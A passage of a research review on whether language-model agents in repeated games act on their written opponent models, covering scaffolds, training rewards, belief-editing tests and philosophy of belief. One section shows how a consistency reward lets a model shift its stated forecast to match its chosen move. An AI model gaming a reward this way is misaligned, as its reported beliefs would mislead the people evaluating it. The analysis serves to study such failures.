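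Calculating the best response is harder when a move affects what the opponent does later. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies a method for such games called *posterior-sampling best response*. In each round:

1. The language model reads the rules, the history and a menu of strategies that the opponent might be following. It names one, and the prompt tells it to pick each strategy as often as the evidence makes it likely.
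2. A program simulates the coming rounds, trying each of the agent's own candidate strategies against the named one.
3. The program picks the candidate with the highest average payoff and plays its next move.

The language model supplies the belief, and outside code does all the optimising. If the call to the model fails, the code also chooses which strategy to attribute to the opponent, based on how well each one fits the history.

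The program simulates several rounds because, as with tit-for-tat, defecting can pay more in the next round but less over the whole game.

Responding to one sampled hypothesis is usually worse than weighing them all. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, Kang proves that the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent samples name different strategies. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the limit is:

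1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18

The loss shrinks as the evidence starts to favour one strategy. Kang proves that if every player uses the method, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. This requires several assumptions:

- The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and samples from them correctly.
- The opponent's true strategy is on the menu, and the agent gives it some probability from the start.
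- Play eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would change the agent's decision problem.
- The agent carries out the plan that the program selects.
- The game doesn't belong to a class that includes rock-paper-scissors.

The first assumption is doubtful for current models, since the open models in the matrix games changed their beliefs too little as the games went on. The proof also gives no limit on how long it takes to reach equilibrium, and an equilibrium can be a poor outcome, such as permanent mutual defection.

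Kang tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small 2026 model, in five games of at least 200 rounds. The prompts described a cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. The table shows how often the two agents followed the pattern in rounds 190 to 200, with ranges across the five games.

| Method | Payoffs known | Payoffs learned from noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|
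| Model answers directly | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Model predicts the next move, then acts | 0% | 0% to 15% |
| Posterior-sampling best response | 99.5% to 100% | 73% to 79% |

With known payoffs, the predict-then-act agents always reached an equilibrium, but never the cooperative pattern. The large gap doesn't show that the model formed better beliefs under posterior sampling, because the prompt had already suggested the right strategy. The model could repeat that label and leave the rest to the program. The program also planned ahead, while the predict-then-act agents were asked only about the next move. Suggesting the wrong strategy in the prompt would show how much the agents relied on the history.

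### Adding an adaptation step

Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, leave more of the work to the language model. Their scaffold, the Reflective Hypothetical Mind, extends the earlier Hypothetical Mind, which writes several hypotheses about the opponent and tests them against the opponent's moves. They say the earlier scaffold often predicts well but doesn't turn its predictions into consistent changes in play.

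Each hypothesis has a score V between −1 and 1. After every round the scaffold sets r to 1 if the hypothesis predicted the opponent's move and to −1 if it didn't, and updates the score:

V + 0.3 × (r − V)

A hypothesis guides play once its score reaches 0.7. Starting from 0, that takes four correct predictions in a row (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76). One mistake lowers a perfect score of 1 to 0.4. Against an opponent that randomly plays rock 80% of the time, the hypothesis "it will play rock" would average only 0.6. When no hypothesis qualifies, the scaffold uses the newest one, which may be untested.

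The new adaptation step gives each candidate strategy a score:

(1 − λ) × expected payoff − λ × regret

The expected payoff comes from the best hypothesis, and the regret is how far the strategy falls short of the best reply. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. However, the scaffold keeps its current strategy while results are good, so a changed belief doesn't have to change the move. When results are not good, the scaffold tries another candidate or asks the model to write a new one.

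The formula also can't explain by itself one of the main results, that the agent restored cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator pays 10 and cooperating pays 6. With λ at 0.5, defection scores 5 and cooperation scores 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. Defection also scores higher if the scaffold predicts defection, whatever the value of λ. So either the agent's candidate strategies covered several rounds, or the cooperation came from something else, such as GPT-4o's written reflections on earlier rounds.

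Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the agent's play converges to a Nash equilibrium if the opponent's strategy stays fixed, the true strategy is among the hypotheses, and the regret updates are bounded and unbiased. The argument supports only the weaker claim that the agent learns the best response to that opponent, which need not produce an equilibrium because the opponent may not be best-responding. Also, each update moves a hypothesis's score by a fixed fraction, so the score never settles if the hypothesis is sometimes wrong. The proof is therefore convincing only for opponents that a hypothesis can predict every time.

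In the experiments, GPT-4o (a 2024 model) played five matches of 10 to 30 rounds in each condition. It generally did best with the full scaffold in the Battle of the Sexes and rock-paper-scissors. In a game about dividing troops between battlefields, the full scaffold's lead grew with the number of troops. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o did better without any scaffold against three of the six opponents.

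These comparisons vary which modules are present but don't manipulate the content of the beliefs. Shuffling the hypotheses between matches would test whether that content affects the moves. The full scaffold adds both reflection and adaptation to Hypothetical Mind, so comparing the two systems can't separate the effects of these additions.

### Training for consistency

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for agreement between the parts of its answer. The model wrote a probability for the opponent's next move, the move it expected, its best response and its final move. For each answer it received:

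- 0.25 minus the squared error of its probability
- 0.05 for a valid format
- 0.05 for each of the three links between neighbouring parts that was consistent

After 120 updates, the three links were consistent in 99.5%, 99.1% and 100% of answers. But in 120 new matches, the average squared error of the forecasts was 0.117, compared with 0.078 for always answering 0.5. The forecasts tended to fall when the true probability rose (a correlation of −0.21), and the model lost 4.4 points per match on average. In an earlier run, one version always played the best response it had named, yet its forecasts had an average squared error of 0.43 in one role against one opponent, where always answering 0.5 would have given at most 0.25.

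Training rewarded accurate forecasts as well as consistency, but consistency is much easier to learn. The model only has to make its answer agree with itself, whereas to forecast well it has to work out how the opponent behaves. The researchers also trained the model on a fixed set of 300 recorded decisions but tested it on games it played after the update. They suggest that this difference may have hurt the forecasts, but they haven't established that it did.

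A model can also earn the consistency reward by fitting its belief to its move. Suppose a seeker wins by matching the opponent, who goes left with probability 0.3. The table shows the reward for three possible answers, without the format bonus.

| Forecast for left | Final move | Accuracy | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Right | 0.250 | 0.15 | 0.400 |
| 0.30 | Left | 0.250 | 0.10 | 0.350 |
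| 0.51 | Left | 0.206 | 0.15 | 0.356 |

The first answer is best, but a model that stubbornly goes left earns slightly more by changing its forecast to 0.51 than by reporting 0.30. If the reward covered only consistency, the first and third answers would earn the same. Xie and colleagues don't show that their model changed its forecasts to match its moves, but the reward allows it.

Their other runs used a reward that makes this harder. The model received a reward of 0.95 for correctly predicting the opponent's actual move, and further rewards for its best response and final move only if that prediction was right. After 600 updates, it won 38 points per match as the seeker and 33 as the hider against an opponent that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. It roughly broke even against an opponent that models how other players learn, and lost 9 and 17.5 points to GPT-5.4.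 There are no matching results from before this training, so the effect of the training is unknown.

### When a belief determines the prediction but means the opposite

Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, built the link between belief and action into a model that predicts what people do in wildfires. It tracks six beliefs, such as "my home would be damaged" and "I might become injured", and how they strengthen or weaken one another. A language model turns survey texts into numbers, and other trained parts of the system estimate the beliefs and use them to predict actions.

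The researchers kept the observations fixed and flipped some of the beliefs. They counted beliefs below 0.2 or above 0.8 as strong, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as weak. They changed each flipped belief to 0 or 1, whichever was farther from its original value.

| Beliefs flipped | Predicted next step changed | Predicted evacuation decision changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 65% | 16% |
| Weak | 16% | 3% |

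Some of this difference comes from the size of the edits. Flipping a strong belief changes it by at least 0.8, while flipping a weak one changes it by 0.5 to 0.6. Cases may also differ in how many beliefs fall into each range.

Chen and colleagues conclude that beliefs have a causal influence on the predicted actions. That is true within their model, which predicts actions only from beliefs, but it doesn't show that the residents acted on those beliefs. The result is also weak evidence about agents in a game, because the system predicts other people's choices and makes no moves itself. An agent that writes down a belief can still choose its move directly from the history.

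Another of their tests shows that a belief can control a prediction and still be wrong. The model learns from people's actions without being told their beliefs, and during training it infers those beliefs partly from the action it has to explain. To keep the beliefs true to their labels, the researchers tie them to the word meanings encoded in the language model. With this tie, the beliefs correlated with what residents reported at 0.18 to 0.41. Without it, all six correlations were negative, from −0.23 to −0.34, yet the model still predicted 87% of next steps correctly, up from 84%, and 86% of evacuation decisions, down from 92%.

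### Rewarding evidence and influence

Rewarding a model's stated beliefs for matching the evidence is one way to stop it from fitting them to its moves. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) does this with three small vision-language models, in tasks where the agent decides at each turn whether to continue or answer. Rewarding only the outcome also rewards lucky guesses. In one of the comparison methods, another language model checks each stated belief against the latest observation and the true hidden state, but the reward for the decision to continue or answer still depends only on the outcome. An agent trained this way could therefore learn to write accurate beliefs without learning to use them.

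The paper's own method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, bases the reward on the evidence and is meant to make agents act on what they believe. But only editing the beliefs after training could show that they cause the decisions.

Developers could also edit the agent's stated beliefs during training. In the earlier game, they could run the same decision with a stated belief of 0.6 and again with 0.2, and reward the agent for playing A in the first case and B in the second. An agent that always plays A, or looks only at the history, would earn half the reward. Nobody appears to have trained game-playing agents this way. Such training would also teach the agent to act on beliefs that the history contradicts, including its own mistaken ones. In a small matrix game, a program can make the move follow from the stated belief without any training, so this approach would be most useful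 in settings such as open-ended negotiation, where no program can easily calculate the best response.

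## Does acting on a written opponent model amount to modelling a mind?

When a program reads an agent's forecast and plays the best response to it, the written opponent model certainly determines the move. But few people would conclude that the agent understands its opponent as someone with beliefs and aims. That is a much stronger claim, and two others lie in between:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
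|---|---|
| The text affects the move. | Changing only the text shifts the share of each move by more than chance would. |
| The content of the text affects the move in a sensible direction. | Opposite edits have opposite effects, and true beliefs help more than shuffled ones. |
| The agent formed this content accurately from evidence. | Its forecasts follow changes in the history and beat a constant guess against new opponents. |
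| The content represents what the opponent believes or wants, and not just what it usually does. | The agent responds correctly when an opponent's beliefs change but its past moves don't. |

Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. The student model in the negotiation study wrote well-calibrated beliefs that had almost no effect on its actions. GPT-5.4 played better with the opponent's true beliefs than with shuffled ones, but it hadn't formed those beliefs itself. An agent could also satisfy the first three claims without modelling a mind, just as a farmer can study the clouds, write "it will probably rain" and bring in the hay without thinking that the clouds want anything.

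### Can a belief be on a page?

Functional accounts define a belief as any state that changes with the evidence and guides what its owner does, wherever that state is located. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) applied this idea to written notes.

Clark and Chalmers give the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and does the same. Clark and Chalmers argue that if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. They also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and so walks there instead. This comparison is much like a belief edit, since only the text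 differs and the action changes with it.

Otto rarely acts without checking his notebook, can easily access its contents, and automatically trusts them. He also accepted the information in the past, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that a belief requires this.

The profiles in Wang and colleagues' poker study have some of these features, since the agent wrote them itself and saw them at every decision. But editing one score in a profile changed hardly more moves than rerunning the agent without the edit. If Otto set off for 53rd Street just as often whatever was written in his notebook, we wouldn't say that the notebook contained his beliefs.

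Clark and Chalmers also ask whether Otto would believe an address that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the answer open. The same question arises when someone edits an agent's forecast, since the agent may accept whatever appears in its input.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, counts any system as a believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. To take this stance, we treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. The method works on a chess computer, which we can expect not to take a knight if that would cost it a rook. We could also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we already knew that it would stay put. Similarly, saying that an agent that always plays A expects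 its partner to cooperate doesn't help us predict anything.

On Dennett's view, an agent's written forecast does not settle what the agent believes. He warns against thinking of beliefs as sentences stored in the head, because language often forces people to state their beliefs more precisely than they hold them. If a diner orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, any number he gives will be more exact than what he wanted. Similarly, an agent that has to give a probability may write 0.6 although nothing that guides its play is so exact. To find out what it believes, we would look for the belief that best predicts its moves across many situations, which might not be 0.6.

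Dennett's example of a very simple believer is a thermostat. We might call one of its states the belief that the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so the state has little content of its own. An opponent model has the same weakness if an agent uses it only to choose between A and B in one game, because the number it contains could just as well be the chance of rain. The model would be more clearly about an opponent if the agent also used it to bargain, bluff and decide what to reveal.

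### Following text without believing it

An agent that acts on a written forecast may only be following an instruction. People also act on what others tell them, and we don't usually deny that they believe it. The difference is that a person normally stops relying on a friend's advice once she learns that the friend made it up.

In the maze experiment, gpt-oss-20b mostly failed a test of this kind, because its answer rarely changed when researchers told it to disregard reasoning taken from another position. A forecast alone might have less influence than that reasoning, which could also name a move.

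### Good moves from simple rules

An agent can also choose well without considering what its opponent thinks. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) compared several ways of playing hide-and-seek. One player tracks how often the opponent chooses each place. Another repeats a choice that won and switches after a loss. A third gradually learns to prefer choices that have succeeded. None of these players considers the opponent's beliefs. A player that did would predict the opponent's next move from what the opponent expects it to do.

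These players are hard to distinguish by their moves. Devaine and colleagues simulated the player that tracks frequencies and others that reason about beliefs to different depths, then tried to predict each player's choices from a weighted sum of both sides' past moves. The predictions were correct for 86% of the frequency tracker's choices and still for 72% of the deepest reasoner's. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

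To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher needs opponents with the same past moves but different beliefs. Suppose the agent is the seeker and faces two hiders, each of whom has hidden on the left in 14 of 20 rounds. Both expect the agent to repeat its last choice, so they hide in the other place. The agent last looked on the left. One hider saw this, but a faulty screen showed the other a search on the right. The agent knows all this and has to choose where to look next.

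| How the agent chooses | Hider who saw the search | Hider with the faulty screen |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the hider's past moves | Left | Left |
| Assumes the hider avoids the agent's last choice | Right | Right |
| Works out what the hider believes | Right | Left |

The first hider expects a search on the left and hides on the right, while the second expects the opposite and hides on the left. Only an agent that works out what each hider believes will find both.

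A sceptic could reply that the agent has only learned another rule, that hiders avoid the place shown on their screens. The researcher could then mislead the hider in other ways, such as with a false rumour or a blocked view. A rule that covered all of these cases would be hard to distinguish from an understanding of belief, and Dennett would probably see no difference between the two.

The hide-and-seek tests can't settle whether acting on a written opponent model amounts to modelling a mind, because GPT-5.4 played well when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's beliefs but was poor at estimating them itself.

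Devaine and colleagues found evidence that people reason about others' beliefs. The 26 people they analysed played the same game under two descriptions, once believing they were playing hide-and-seek against each other and once believing they were choosing between slot machines. In fact they always played against programs, some of which reasoned about the player's beliefs. People beat those programs when they thought they were playing against a person and lost when they thought they were gambling. Models of belief reasoning explained their choices best only in the hide-and-seek version.

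Researchers could describe an agent's opponent in these two ways as well, although the new wording might change the agent's moves for other reasons.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for deciding whether a representation in a language model is enough like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a degree. They designed the standards for internal activations because they thought a model's behaviour alone was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. With some adjustment, the standards also apply to stated beliefs.

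*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. True beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But accuracy can be misleading, as Herrmann and Levinstein found when they tested earlier probes for truth. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added sentences containing "not". The probes had probably detected something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. An agent's forecasts could similarly look accurate just because most opponents in a test cooperate.

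*Coherence* means that the beliefs fit together. An agent that gives its partner a 0.6 probability of cooperating in the next round should give 0.4 when asked about refusal instead. It should also give no more than 0.6 to the partner cooperating in both of the next two rounds. Coherence is not enough by itself, because an agent could give perfectly coherent answers about what players usually do without ever considering its current partner.

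*Uniformity* means that the model represents its beliefs in the same way across subjects, so a method for reading them in one subject also works in another. Written forecasts are easy to read anywhere, but their connection to moves can vary. Qwen2.5-7B usually named the best response to its own forecast when it played the hider, but not when it played the seeker, so a reader couldn't interpret its forecasts the same way in both roles.

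*Use* means that the model relies on the representation as one would on a belief, so it generally performs worse when someone replaces a true belief with a false one. Belief edits test this directly. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a belief's effect also depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but act on them differently. The sellers who included a longer warranty for free may have been using their beliefs about the buyer for some purpose other than making more money.

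Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a language model's beliefs should change over time. This matters for opponent models because each round brings new evidence. An agent could meet all four of their standards in round 10 and still fail to notice that its opponent had changed strategy by round 20. It could also meet all four with beliefs about dice, so meeting them doesn't show that an agent is modelling a mind.

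### Do people know why they chose?

People's explanations of their own choices are a useful comparison. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what caused a choice, and instead give a reason that seems plausible. In one study, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

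In another study, most readers said that a passage made a story more moving, although removing it made no measurable difference. People who hadn't read the passage predicted almost the same effect. Both groups may have relied on a shared idea of what moves readers.

An agent's explanation of its move could be wrong in the same way. Llama 3.1 70B's preference for the label A is as arbitrary as the shoppers' preference for items on the right, and a plausible explanation would be unlikely to include it. But Nisbett and Wilson asked people for their reasons after they had chosen, whereas a forecast that an agent writes before it moves could be a cause of the move. Their findings therefore apply more to a sentence such as "I chose A because my partner will cooperate" than to the forecast alone. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept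 that their studies don't show people could never be right.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might not know that the position of the stockings affected her, yet know how she compared them. Likewise, an agent might correctly describe how it compared payoffs without mentioning that it leans towards option A.

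Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can be quite accurate about such comparisons. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine features, then reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate, so participants probably weren't just inferring their reasons from what they had chosen.

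The same comparison would be useful for agents. A researcher could show another model the history and the agent's moves, and ask it how the agent had weighed them. If its answer were as accurate as the agent's own account, that account would not be evidence that the agent has special access to its reasons.

### The same answers by different computations

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the dispute over theory of mind to researchers asking different questions. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by predictions and functional theory of mind by payoffs, so both concern behaviour.

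Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which an animal or child that touches a mark on its forehead is taken to recognise its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to pass the test without recognising its reflection, by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot.

They prefer to study computations because no set of tests can cover everything that theory of mind allows people to do. Harder tests help expose shortcuts, but they also require other skills. In one such test, a transparent bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Several models still predicted that a person looking at it would expect chocolate, and people also did worse on altered stories of this kind. A model might fail this test because it doesn't understand transparency. The example with the faulty screen has the same problem, since an agent could fail by losing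 track of who saw what.

Requiring an agent's computations to match a human's may also be too strict. An agent could represent its opponent's beliefs in a way that no person does and still use them correctly.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for the computations themselves by identifying units in 20 language models that responded differently to questions about mental states than to similar questions about facts. In one test story, a player means to offer half of €20, but a glitch changes the offer to €1 and the other player rejects it. The model has to say what the second player believes about the offer or, in the control version, how much money that player ends up with.

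The researchers then switched off the selected units, which made up at most 1% of the total. Accuracy on theory-of-mind questions fell slightly more than when they switched off the same number of the least active units, which suggests that the selected units help the models answer such questions. But switching them off had a similar effect on tasks that only require keeping track of objects, so the units may not be specific to reasoning about minds. The study also had the models answer questions about stories rather than choose moves in a game.

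### How to read an agent's opponent model

To predict an agent's next move from its written opponent model, we don't need to know whether the model causes the move. A reliable association between the two is enough, even if the history of play produces both. But the text is useful only if it improves on predictions made from the history alone. If the history alone predicts 85% of moves and adding the opponent model raises this to 86%, the text is almost useless for prediction, however often it agrees with the move. The association also may not hold when the payoffs or the opponent change.

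Explaining a move takes more evidence, such as belief edits in similar situations. Even then, the explanation may be incomplete, because the agent may also use information about its opponent that it never writes down.

A reader may instead want to learn about the opponent, in which case the text only has to be accurate, whether or not the agent uses it. The negotiation student's beliefs could help a human negotiator even though the student mostly ignored them.

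A written opponent model calls for the most caution when the opponent may be mistaken or deceived. An agent that has only learned its opponent's habits can forecast moves accurately for a hundred rounds and then go wrong as soon as the opponent acts on a false belief. Writing "my opponent thinks" is weak evidence that the agent will predict such moves better, unless someone has tested it in a case where the opponent's beliefs and habits would lead to different moves.
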